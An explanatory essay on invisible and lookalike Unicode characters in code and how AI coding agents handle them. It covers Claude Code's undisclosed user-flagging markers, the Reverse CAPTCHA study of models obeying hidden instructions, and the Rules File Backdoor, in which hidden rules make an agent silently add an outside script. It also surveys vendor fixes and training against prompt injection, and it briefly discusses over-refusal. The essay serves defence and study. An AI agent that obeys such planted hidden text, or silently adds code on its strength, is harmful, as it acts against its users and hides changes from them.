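The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, who traced the feature to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The software checked the computer's time zone and its proxy, a server that relays internet traffic, for signs of a user in China or a connection to a Chinese AI lab. Depending on the result, it changed the date format and replaced the apostrophe with a lookalike in a line of the prompt, from which Anthropic could read the result. Malwarebytes' *Claude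 Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) notes that the line still looked like ordinary English to users and most developers reading logs.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, described the feature on X as "an experiment we launched in March". It was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Shihipar said the team had since added stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the feature, and would finish removing it in the next day's release. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives the same explanation. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account as of 7 July.

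The explanation covers the purpose of the markers but not Anthropic's failure to disclose them. Anthropic didn't mention the check in the release notes for version 2.1.91. Secrecy is useful here because resellers can remove a marker they know about. But LegitMichel777 argued that skilled attackers could easily get around the check anyway, and called the hidden reporting "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so users have to rely on its makers to tell them what it does.

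Alibaba banned employees from using Claude Code at work starting 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes an internal notice that cites "back-door risks". Alibaba was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had accused it a month earlier of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post, which published Shen's article.

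The reports describe changes to the prompt, not to users' source files, so comparing a file before and after an edit would not have revealed them. Malwarebytes advises concerned developers to use a test environment to capture the complete requests a coding tool sends, and to search those requests for unusual Unicode characters.

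## Hidden text that gives the agent instructions

The lookalike apostrophes in Claude Code's prompt carried information about users to Anthropic. Whoever writes a file can also use invisible characters to give instructions to an agent that reads it. This is a kind of prompt injection, which means putting instructions that did not come from the agent's user into a file or tool result for the agent to follow.

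Trojan Source deceives a human reviewer, and the harm comes later, when a computer runs the code. Invisible instructions do harm as soon as an agent obeys them, so they can be in a file that never runs, such as a README. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a notice on files with bidi controls, because a compiler may interpret these files differently from a reader. When GitHub (2025) added a notice for hidden Unicode text, it said AI was especially likely to read such a file differently from a person.

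According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, security researcher Riley Goodside shared the technique, using tag characters, on 11 January 2024.

Compiler warnings and comparisons of names don't find these instructions, but a scan for invisible characters does.

### Treating the text as data

An agent that finds invisible text should not follow any instructions in it. It should continue the user's task and tell the user where the text is.

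OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars agents from following instructions in files unless the user would want them to. For example, someone who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow relevant code comments and the project's AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents. To judge what the user meant, the model should consider where the text came from and how much the user probably knows about it. The spec gives an AGENTS.md file in the current folder more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust.

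Invisible text fails this test even in an AGENTS.md file, because users can't knowingly authorize instructions they can't see. The file's visible instructions still apply. If a team writes them in Persian, the zero-width non-joiners they contain are part of normal spelling.

OpenAI also lets a model ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task. But an agent that finds invisible instructions should tell the user, because the text stays in the file and a less careful agent may obey it later. Another example in the Spec is a better guide. A user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for private data and forward it to a stranger. The approved reply drafts the summary the user wanted, mentions the request, and asks whether the user meant it.

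In a third example, a company wiki page mixes ordinary security advice with orders to weaken the company's accounts, and the model asks for confirmation before changing anything. An agent that finds invisible text in AGENTS.md can be a little less strict and keep following harmless visible lines, such as a rule about indentation. But it should ask before following a line that tells it to install, delete or send something, because whoever hid the text may have written that line too.

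Hidden text doesn't prove bad intent. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes how an instructor can hide text in an assignment brief to catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer. The reference list in Karliner's *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (2025) contains an invisible instruction for AI readers to print some emoji and add a joke about getting hacked. An agent that summarises the article should mention this instruction but not follow it.

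### How often models obeyed in Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA*, by independent researcher Marcus Graves, tested five models on trivia questions containing an invisible instruction. The instruction told the model to give a wrong answer, so the reply showed whether the model had followed it.

Graves wrote 30 questions and used two kinds of hidden text, one made of tag characters and the other of zero-width characters. Each kind came with four levels of hint:

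- no hint
- a system prompt that named the characters and said they contained a hidden instruction
- a system prompt that also explained how to decode them
- the same explanation, with the hidden text worded as an attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions

A control version with no hidden text brought the total to 270 cases. Each model answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, at least three times each, producing 8,308 outputs. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

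| Model | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Tools made such a difference because a model that can run code can decode the characters exactly instead of guessing. The replies that followed the hidden instructions typically contained decoding code.

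The high rates depended on hints. The table averages all four levels, but an attacker who can only plant text in a file can't add decoding rules to the system prompt. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% with tools off and between 0 and 11% with tools on. With both tools and hints, it reached 98% to 100% in the worst combinations. Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and those without hints as a measure of how easily hidden text influences them. The hints may also have made obedience seem reasonable, because a model whose system prompt describes a hidden instruction and explains how to read it could treat the task as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

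A later ranking in the paper, labelled "tools ON", gives lower figures than the table. Its figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is 25.0%, exactly midway between the two columns above, so the ranking probably combines both conditions.

The effect of hostile wording is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 followed 32.0% of the harmless instructions and 23.9% of the hostile ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed 43.7% and 59.6%. Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have overridden Sonnet's safety training. But the hostile version always came with full decoding rules, and the harmless figure appears to include questions with no hints, so better hints could explain Sonnet's increase. The drop for Opus may also understate how much the hostile wording reduced its compliance.

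Even an 11% rate would be serious for a file that an agent reads every day. If the agent had an independent 11% chance of obeying the hidden text in each session, it would have about a 50% chance of obeying at least once in six sessions. This rate is only a rough guide for coding agents, because the study put the hidden text in the question itself and asked for a harmless wrong answer. A model may be less likely to obey text in a file, or a request to run a command.

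Newer models have replaced all five, and no one seems to have published the same test on the newer ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that a later OpenAI model was better at resisting direct prompt injection, but those were general tests, not tests of invisible text.

### Decoding the text when a user asks

Users may have good reasons to want hidden text decoded. For example, if the text told agents to copy passwords, the team needs to know which passwords to change. An agent can reasonably decode hidden text when asked, but it should not do so on its own initiative, because in Graves's results, agents that obeyed hidden text had usually decoded it first.

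The decoded message should have no more authority than the file it came from. The agent can quote it to the user as a finding, but should not act on it unless the user asks. The request to decode must also come from the user. A visible comment in the same file that tells the agent to decode the next line is also untrusted, and following it would give the attacker the kind of hint that raised compliance so much in the study.

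Graves suggests that agent software treat decoding code as suspicious, and gives Python's "ord" function as one sign of it. This function returns a character's code point as a number, so a script that scans for invisible characters would probably use it too. A rule that flagged every use would therefore flag defensive scripts as well as attacks. It makes more sense to flag code that turns invisible characters into readable text when nobody has asked for that.

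The user can also read the hidden message without it entering the agent's context. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a scanner that saves decoded runs of tag characters to a report file for a person to read.

### Why project instruction files need closer review

In March 2025, Pillar Security described an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. A rules file tells a coding agent how to work on a project, such as which coding standards to follow. Pillar hid instructions in a rules file that looked harmless, then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent added a script from an outside site to the page and didn't mention it in its reply. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that GitHub Copilot did the same.

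This was a demonstration by a company that sells AI security, and it doesn't show how often the attack works or whether anyone has used it on a real project. But a bad rules file can do more damage than most source files because it affects every later session for everyone on the team and often survives when someone copies the project. Developers also share these files on forums and in project templates, where few people check them carefully.

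Agents also read rules files differently from source code, because a rules file is almost all instructions, while an instruction to the agent in a source file is unusual enough to arouse suspicion. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt* (2025) makes this point about skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. A defence that looks for instructions among data can't work on a skill file, because every line is an instruction.

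A reviewer first has to know which files to check. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports a collection of 480 rules files from GitHub, of which 234 were named AGENTS.md, 110 were named CLAUDE.md, 96 were Cursor rules, and the rest were for Gemini, Copilot and Windsurf or in an older Cursor format. These names are a useful starting list for a scan, but the collection wasn't a random sample, so the numbers don't show how common each type is.

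Karliner recommends reviewing rules files as strictly as executable code and looking specifically for invisible characters. If the agent's software loads AGENTS.md into the prompt at the start of a session, the model receives any hidden text before it can scan for it. The software should therefore scan these files before it loads them, and again whenever they change.

Such a scan doesn't have to produce many false alarms. Embrace The Red scanned two public collections of skills and found only ordinary emoji and a few test cases for security scanners. The scanner it used gives a high rating to runs of more than ten tag characters, or to more than 100 scattered through a file. The Scottish flag emoji has only six, so it doesn't get a high rating.

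If an agent finds hidden text in a rules file, it should also get the user's decision before copying the file somewhere that would spread the attack, such as a new project template.

### Filtering, training and warning

**Removing the characters** before the model receives them is the most direct defence. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends this for all tag characters. The drawback is small, since the model just receives a plain black flag in place of the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. A more careful filter could recognise and keep the region codes in those flags. AWS also warns that in Java, removing some characters can join the pieces of another tag character, so its code repeats the process until nothing changes.

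Zero-width characters are much harder to filter. Graves warns that removing all of them would damage text in Indic scripts and emoji that need joiners, and would misspell the Persian word for "up to date". Graves recommends that filters look for the patterns that hidden messages use.

A filter that removes only tag characters still lets through instructions written in zero-width characters, and the Reverse CAPTCHA results may be an example. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters but almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that OpenAI's tokenizer or training data is the reason. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that OpenAI removes tag characters, so they may also never have reached the model.

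When a filter removes hidden characters, the coding agent's model works from different text than the file on disk. The model can't flag characters it never received, and may tell the user that the file is clean. An edit that needs an exact match can fail on a line with missing characters. If the agent rewrites the whole file, it also deletes legitimate hidden characters, such as those in the Scottish flag emoji. The filter should therefore change only the model's copy, and mark each removal with a visible note giving the location and number of characters, so that the agent can tell the user.

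**Training the model** to ignore hidden instructions can also protect against visible ones, which no character filter will catch. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to rank instructions by their source made it better at resisting malicious text in tool outputs. But a trained model may still obey such text. Training also helps less with rules files, because the model has good reason to follow those.

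GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains why models find it difficult to tell a user's request from a tool's output. The editor labels the two separately, but the server combines them into one long text before the model processes it. In GitHub's tests, tool outputs misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time.

**Warning the user** leaves the text intact and lets someone who knows the project decide what to do. GitHub's notice advises opening the file in an editor that shows hidden characters and checking that each one is necessary. But the notice appears only on GitHub's website, so a user whose agent downloads the project may never see it. A warning can also come too late if the agent has already obeyed the hidden instructions. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger suggests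 making the characters visible in the agent's interface, but he thinks it is more practical to remove them from both the model's input and its output.

A coding agent needs a filter, training and a warning to the user. The filter should remove long runs of tag characters from the copy of the text that the model reads, but keep joiners in ordinary words. Training is the backup for hidden text that the filter misses, and the warning lets the user clean up the file. Limiting what the agent can do also helps if all three fail. VS Code, for example, has a restricted mode for unfamiliar projects, which turns off the Copilot chat extension.

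### What the companies have done

Much of the public record comes from posts by Rehberger, who reported the problem to several companies and published their replies. The posts are one researcher's account, and most describe products as they were in 2025.

OpenAI has published rules and training research on untrusted text, but the report that it filters out tag characters comes from Embrace The Red. In 2025, Rehberger knew of no other vendor that had dealt with the problem in the model or its API, and the others left it to the developers who build products on their models.

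Some of those developers acted quickly. Rehberger told Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025 that its coding agent, Amp, followed invisible instructions, and the company soon fixed the problem, apparently by cleaning the input. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, AWS received the report on 5 July 2025 and declared the problem resolved by 8 August, but said it would not publish an advisory. Windsurf acknowledged a May 2025 report, then stopped replying. After Rehberger began publishing, it said it was working on fixes.

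**Google** has been less consistent. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that the problem was first reported for Gemini on 22 February 2024 and that Google accepted the report as a valid bug. By August 2025, Google had still not fixed it in the model or in Jules, its coding agent, and Gemini 2.5 was better at following hidden text than earlier versions.

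Google gave the security firm FireTail a different answer, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. It said this was not a security bug because it "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person into doing something. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives its user a misleading summary, but a coding agent like Jules can write and run code without anyone being tricked.

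In FireTail's tests, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to hidden instructions, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted them. FireTail tested chatbots, whereas Graves gave the models hints and a coding tool, which may explain why their results for Claude seem to conflict. A chatbot's resistance may not carry over to an agent built on the same model.

Anthropic appears to have changed its approach. Embrace The Red's understanding in August 2025 was that the company didn't intend to fix the problem in its models, which left it to developers such as Amazon. When Rehberger repeated an earlier demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused to follow it. Rehberger couldn't tell whether Anthropic had done this on purpose, and found no such protection for skills on claude.ai. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) describes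 a related fix from August 2026 that stops invisible characters from hiding part of a command in the approval prompt.

In March 2025, Cursor and GitHub told Pillar that users were responsible for guarding against the Rules File Backdoor. Cursor gave the same answer after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub said users must review the suggestions they accept from Copilot, but on 1 May it introduced its notice about hidden text and linked to Pillar's research. Before then, GitHub gave reviewers no sign that a rules file contained invisible characters.

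## Telling the user what was found

GitHub's notice about hidden text covers a whole file, so the reader still has to find the characters and work out whether they matter. A coding agent that has scanned and read the file can usually do both and tell the user the result in a few sentences.

### A good warning and a poor one

Suppose the C function that should clear a table, but clears only its diagonal, is in a file called "matrix.c". This would be a poor warning:

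> Warning: matrix.c contains suspicious Unicode characters, possibly a homoglyph attack. Please review the file before continuing.

The user opens the file, sees ordinary code and learns nothing. The warning gives no location and no consequence, and it may accuse a colleague of an attack when the cause was a typing mistake. A better warning about the same letter would be:

> In matrix.c, the inner loop's counter on line 4 looks like "i" but is a Cyrillic letter (U+0456, CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER BYELORUSSIAN-UKRAINIAN I). Line 5 uses the Latin "i", so the function clears only the diagonal of the table. It can also write past the end of a row if there are more rows than columns. Someone may have typed the letter with a Ukrainian keyboard layout switched on. I haven't changed the file. I can rename the counter to "j" on lines 4 and 5, or first show you the commit that added the Cyrillic letter.

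The code point lets the user search for the letter, and the name identifies its alphabet. Quoting the line would not be enough, because the letter would look normal in the quotation too, and the model might type a Latin "i" while copying it. For an invisible character, it is best to give the neighbouring letters, because "between the V and the e of Version" is easier to find than a column number.

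The warning should also state whether the character changes what the program does or only how the code looks. The table lists four more findings.

| Finding | What it changes | Likely innocent explanation | Choices for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray non-joiner in "Version" | Meaning: the program looks for a variable that doesn't exist | A slip on a Persian keyboard | Delete it, or check other files for the same name first |
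| Right-to-left mark in the C++ error message | Display only, but it hides a real bug | Text copied from a Hebrew or Arabic document | Put the two strings in the right order and remove the mark |
| Unclosed control in a Hebrew message | Display of the rest of the line | A translation tool that didn't close it | Close it, or leave it and tell the translators |
| Thousands of variation selectors next to a decoder | Meaning: a hidden program runs | None | Keep the file as evidence and find out how it arrived |

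An agent should offer an innocent explanation only if it fits the evidence. A typing mistake can explain a single Cyrillic letter, but not code that decodes invisible characters.

### Making invisible characters visible

In UTS #55, Leroy and Davis suggest choosing the mark for each kind of invisible character according to how common it is. Joiners and non-joiners are common in some languages, so their marks should be as unobtrusive as the small dot that many editors use for a space. They suggest a thin vertical bar drawn over the text for a non-joiner, and the same bar with a small "x" on top for a joiner. Neither mark takes up any width, because a marker inserted between two letters would change how they connect.

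Leroy and Davis would prefer no mark where a joiner or non-joiner has its expected effect. The stray non-joiner in "Version" would then get a bar, but the one in the Persian word for "up to date" would not. They treat variation selectors similarly, with an outline around the visible character that the selector follows.

Single direction marks get small bent arrows, since a formatting tool may insert many of them between the parts of a statement. Direction controls that open or close a stretch of text are rarer, but they are harder to handle because one pair can sit inside another. For these, Leroy and Davis recommend prominent labels with the standard abbreviations, such as RLE for "right-to-left embedding", which are easier to read than code point numbers. The label goes before an opening control and after a closing one.

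Showing a character must not cancel its effect. If an editor replaced the controls in the Arabic sentence about YouTube and Google with labels, the sentence would again read as if Google were the subsidiary. Displaying Arabic letters one by one from left to right is also misleading. Leroy and Davis give an example of a string that looks like a badly drawn "welcome" when displayed this way, although the program would print "forbidden father".

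An agent that writes to a terminal or chat window usually can't draw bars and outlines over text. It can instead give the original string, a translation, and a list of code points, one per line. The list shows what the file contains, and the translation keeps a user who can't read the language from being misled by the layout. Even the original string may display incorrectly in some terminals. Anthropic has had to fix how Claude Code displays Hebrew and Arabic in Windows Terminal and in Visual Studio Code's built-in terminal.

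### What users see in their editors

The user will probably check a warning by opening the file, so it helps if the agent knows what the editor shows. Leroy and Davis say that since version 1.66, Visual Studio Code has arranged each line according to the structure of the code, so Hebrew text in a string no longer rearranges the statement around it. Contrary to their advice, it lays out every comment from left to right, which can put the parts of a Hebrew comment in the wrong order.

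In January 2024, Visual Studio Code outlined variation selectors as the standard suggests, and Microsoft's Notepad used the suggested marks for joiners and single direction marks. But Endor Labs later found that common tools did not show the selectors in GlassWorm's hidden strings, possibly in part because the outline surrounds one visible character however many selectors follow it. A quotation mark followed by 6,492 selectors would get the same outline as one followed by a single selector, so the agent's warning should include the number of selectors.

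When an agent comments on a proposed change on GitHub, naming the character and the line can save reviewers from opening the file in another editor.

None of these displays is enough for lookalike names, because the two names may be in different files. Leroy and Davis suggest that editors run a separate check for them and mark the results with the wavy underline they use for other problems. An agent can't count on such an underline, so its warning about a lookalike should give the location of both names.

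Colour is also unreliable. If an editor uses it to show where a comment ends, a colour-blind user can miss the boundary. Italics may not help either, because they are uncommon in Hebrew. Leroy and Davis advise changing the brightness and saturation as well as the hue. An agent's warning should make sense as plain text.

### Why an approval prompt must match the command

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. The user decides based on the text in the prompt, so if part of the command is invisible or missing there, the user approves something they haven't read.

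Anthropic fixed two faults of this kind in Claude Code in mid-2026. The first affected the previews of approval prompts that Claude Code can forward to a chat app. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes the fix, released on 15 July, which neutralizes direction overrides, zero-width characters and lookalike quotation marks in these previews. *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms the August fix for invisible characters and tab padding in the approval dialog itself. Another fix that week prevents part of a command from being hidden from Claude Code's automatic permission checks, which matter most when no person reads the command.

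Two later changes deal with commands that the software can't display in full. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 18 August the text in a permission dialog has always matched what the approval covers. The dialog also omits the "don't ask again" option if it can't show everything. That option calls for more caution because it approves future commands too. Since 30 October, users have been unable to approve a recently blocked action that they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it.

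OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on a user's computer, shows invisible format characters as visible escapes in its approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Security* records the code change that added this, and the release notes for version 2026.3.12 list it (OpenClaw, 2026). One test for the change uses a script with a zero width space in its file name. The prompt must show the escape, but the stored command must keep the original character. If OpenClaw deleted the character from the command, it might run a different script whose name lacks it.

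OpenClaw has fixed related problems. According to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, version 2026.3.11 tied each approval to the exact program and arguments that will run. The prompt can still show a simplified version of the command, but only as a second preview. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes another fault the developers fixed, in which the prompt showed a shortened version of very long commands but the full commands ran.

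Using escapes in an approval prompt conflicts with the advice to mark joiners unobtrusively, and it makes a Persian file name harder to read. It is still reasonable, because the user is deciding about one exact file. The agent can give the name in its normal spelling in the sentence before the prompt. It should also point out any lookalike letters in that sentence, since escaping invisible characters doesn't reveal them.

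### How often to warn

An agent should generally give one warning for each cause. If a variable with a Cyrillic letter in its name appears forty times because of the same typing mistake, the user needs only one warning, with where the variable is declared and how many times it is used. But a Cyrillic letter in a function name and an unclosed control character in a comment need separate warnings, even in the same file, because the user may want to fix one and keep the other.

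The agent should first report the findings that change what the program does, and explain each one. It can group the rest in a sentence, such as "Twelve messages in the Hebrew translation file have an unclosed direction control, probably from the same tool", and offer the full list. Once the user has decided about a finding, the agent shouldn't raise it again unless the file changes or someone asks to run the affected code.

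Users may also be more likely to read warnings if they see fewer of them. According to a newsletter from Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic argued in August 2026 that constant approval prompts train developers to click "yes" without reading. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic was promoting auto mode, which uses a classifier to check an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Neither this argument nor Leroy and Davis's prediction that some people would turn off lookalike highlighting shows how often users ignore warnings about hidden characters.

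Some of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code also reduce unnecessary messages. *claude-code v2.1.207* lists a fix for false prompt-injection warnings triggered by the software's own harmless updates. In August, Anthropic removed the line under every call to another agent telling the user that auto mode had allowed the call.

If a user complains about too many warnings, the agent should first check whether it is flagging ordinary spelling, which needs no warning, not even a grouped one.

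### When nobody is watching

An unattended agent that is only reading or editing can continue and put the finding in its final report. But if its next step is to run code that a hidden character disguises, the agent has to wait or skip that step.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code session that reaches a permission prompt pauses until the user responds, and some chat connections can forward the prompt to the user. Waiting is safe but may stall the task overnight. A setting that Anthropic added on 6 November instead denies the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task. That suits a suspicious script, provided the agent explains in its final report what it didn't run and why.

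In auto mode, the user may not see a permission prompt. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's paid plans since 14 August, unless the user or their organization has chosen another mode. The agent therefore can't rely on a prompt to make the user look at a suspicious command. When it knows that a character disguises what will run, it should stop and ask the user.

The agent should not treat silence as permission. Since 3 July, Claude Code's question dialogs no longer continue on their own after a delay unless the user turns that on. Claude Code now also includes in its background task notices that no person has responded, so that the model doesn't act on an approval it made up. Anthropic's rule for when one agent gives part of its work to another is that a message from an agent never counts as the user's approval. If the second agent finds a disguised command,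 it should tell the first, which still has to ask the user.

The agent should report its findings where the user will read them. In August, Anthropic changed Claude Code's instructions to tell the model that the user may not see the output of its commands. If a scan prints "U+0456, line 4", the agent should therefore repeat the finding in its reply. Claude Code's background sessions can also commit their changes and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for others to review. Reviewers may never see the session, so the agent should put any unresolved finding at the top of the pull request's description, with the file and line.

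## Training the behaviour

No one appears to have published work on training models to handle hidden or lookalike characters in code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests training models not to follow hidden instructions they have decoded, but doesn't try it. Wen and colleagues only tested existing models. AI companies may do such training without publishing it, which may be why Claude Code refused invisible instructions in February 2026.

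Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020) describe an early example of related training in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. They altered programs without changing what the programs did, and trained models to be less easily misled by the changes. A coding agent needs to be similarly robust to a harmless non-joiner in a comment, but sensitive to a Cyrillic letter that creates a second variable.

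Several newer methods could teach parts of the behaviour, although their developers had other problems in mind.

### Ranking instructions by source

A model can learn to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and finally tool results, which include the files an agent reads.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's data for training models to follow trusted instructions over lower-ranked ones. Each task has a trusted instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. A second model writes an attack for the slot, tries it on the model in training and revises it. A short Python program then checks whether the answer followed the trusted instruction, and the result is used as the reward. The tasks are deliberately easy, so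 a failure usually means the model ranked the instructions wrongly.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection in agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%, though that test uses a fixed set of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Science and maths scores hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chat against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

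One group of tasks in the data requires answers in ASCII only. This teaches the model to control which characters it writes, but not to notice a strange character in a file.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method in which the model first reasons about how the system's and user's instructions relate. The training data includes both agreeing and conflicting pairs of instructions. Guo and colleagues argue that this approach is more prone to needless refusals and that its fixed attacks are too weak.

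Under the ranking of instructions that Guo and colleagues define, a model ignores a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose a user asks for a web page, and a file contains an invisible instruction to add an extra script to that page. The two instructions are compatible, so the ranking alone gives the model no reason to ignore the second. OpenAI's Model Spec covers this case with a separate rule about untrusted text. Ranking also can't help if the agent's software loads a rules file into a trusted message, because any hidden text in the file then gets that message's rank.

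### Training against prompt injection

Other methods teach a model to ignore every instruction in untrusted text, including those that don't conflict with the user's request. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) builds its examples from ordinary requests. In one, the user asks for a recipe, and the untrusted text names a dish but also contains a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer gives the recipe and the rejected one discusses yoga. Training makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.

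An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was sometimes the user's own request. When the researchers varied the position, a 70-billion-parameter model's success on the agent tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. The finished model obeyed 1.9% of the benchmark's attacks, down from 14.7% before training.

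Those attacks were fixed too. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, allowed an adaptive attacker 800 attempts at each task, and it succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against a Meta-SecAlign model. Their own method reduced this to 8.8%, with no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. They trained on much stronger attacks and also changed the training target. Meta-SecAlign keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it stays useful, but the original model tends to obey injections. SecPO aims for this instead:

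P(answer from the trained model | text with the injection) = P(answer from the original model | text without it)

An agent that met this target exactly would never warn about an injection, because the clean text contains none. The Meta-SecAlign examples also reward saying nothing about the injection, since the preferred answer never mentions the planted question. Both methods therefore support the rule against obeying hidden text, but could make a model less likely to flag that text.

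One Meta-SecAlign result is more encouraging for flagging. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. An agent needs this ability when it tells a user what a hidden message says.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on simulated conversations in which an agent reads emails, documents and other untrusted data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Automated attackers first found instructions that fooled the model. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, kept the replies that did the user's task and ignored the attack, and trained the model to copy those replies. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from a score.

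A set of attacks that fooled Gemini 2.0 92% of the time fooled Gemini 2.5 only 18% of the time. But new attacks tailored to Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability.

The training doesn't seem to have carried over to invisible characters, since Embrace The Red found Gemini 2.5 better at following invisible instructions than earlier versions. A possible explanation from Shi and colleagues is that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

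OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model whose only job is to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defending models earn one for resisting it and finishing their original tasks. Rewarding task completion discourages the defenders from staying safe by doing nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

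The Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in a file, web page or tool result, are closer to hidden text in a repository. TechRepublic reports that Sol failed on an average of 3.77% of those.

Anthropic's reward comes closest to encouraging an agent to flag what it finds. Anthropic shows Claude injections in simulated web content and rewards it when it "correctly identifies and refuses to comply with malicious instructions", but doesn't say whether Claude has to tell the user what it identified. Against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment, Claude Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 8.0%, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card, a later model, Mythos 5, had the best result up to then on an outside test by Gray Swan. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions invisible Unicode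 characters in its account of this training.

### Reasoning from a written policy

An agent also has to choose between flagging, refusing, normalizing and preserving. OpenAI has published a way to train models to apply written rules, though its rules concern harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company used it for GPT-5:

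1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers.
3. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so it has to learn the policy itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, other models score each new answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is the two scores multiplied together.

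A dangerous answer therefore receives no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still receive a good reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative. For example, a refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.6 would receive 0.6.

The researchers compared this with training that rewards a model for refusing correctly. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%. As a side effect, the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though these were probably less severe.

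In principle, the same method could teach an agent to refuse helpfully when a user asks it to run a disguised script. It is less suited to teaching an agent to preserve invisible characters, because models assign the scores. A scoring model that can't detect a missing non-joiner won't lower the score of an agent that deleted it.

### Avoiding needless refusals and warnings

IH-Challenge includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the instructions say is not confidential, and the model fails the task if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resisted attacks slightly better (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and it became much less helpful on safety tests.

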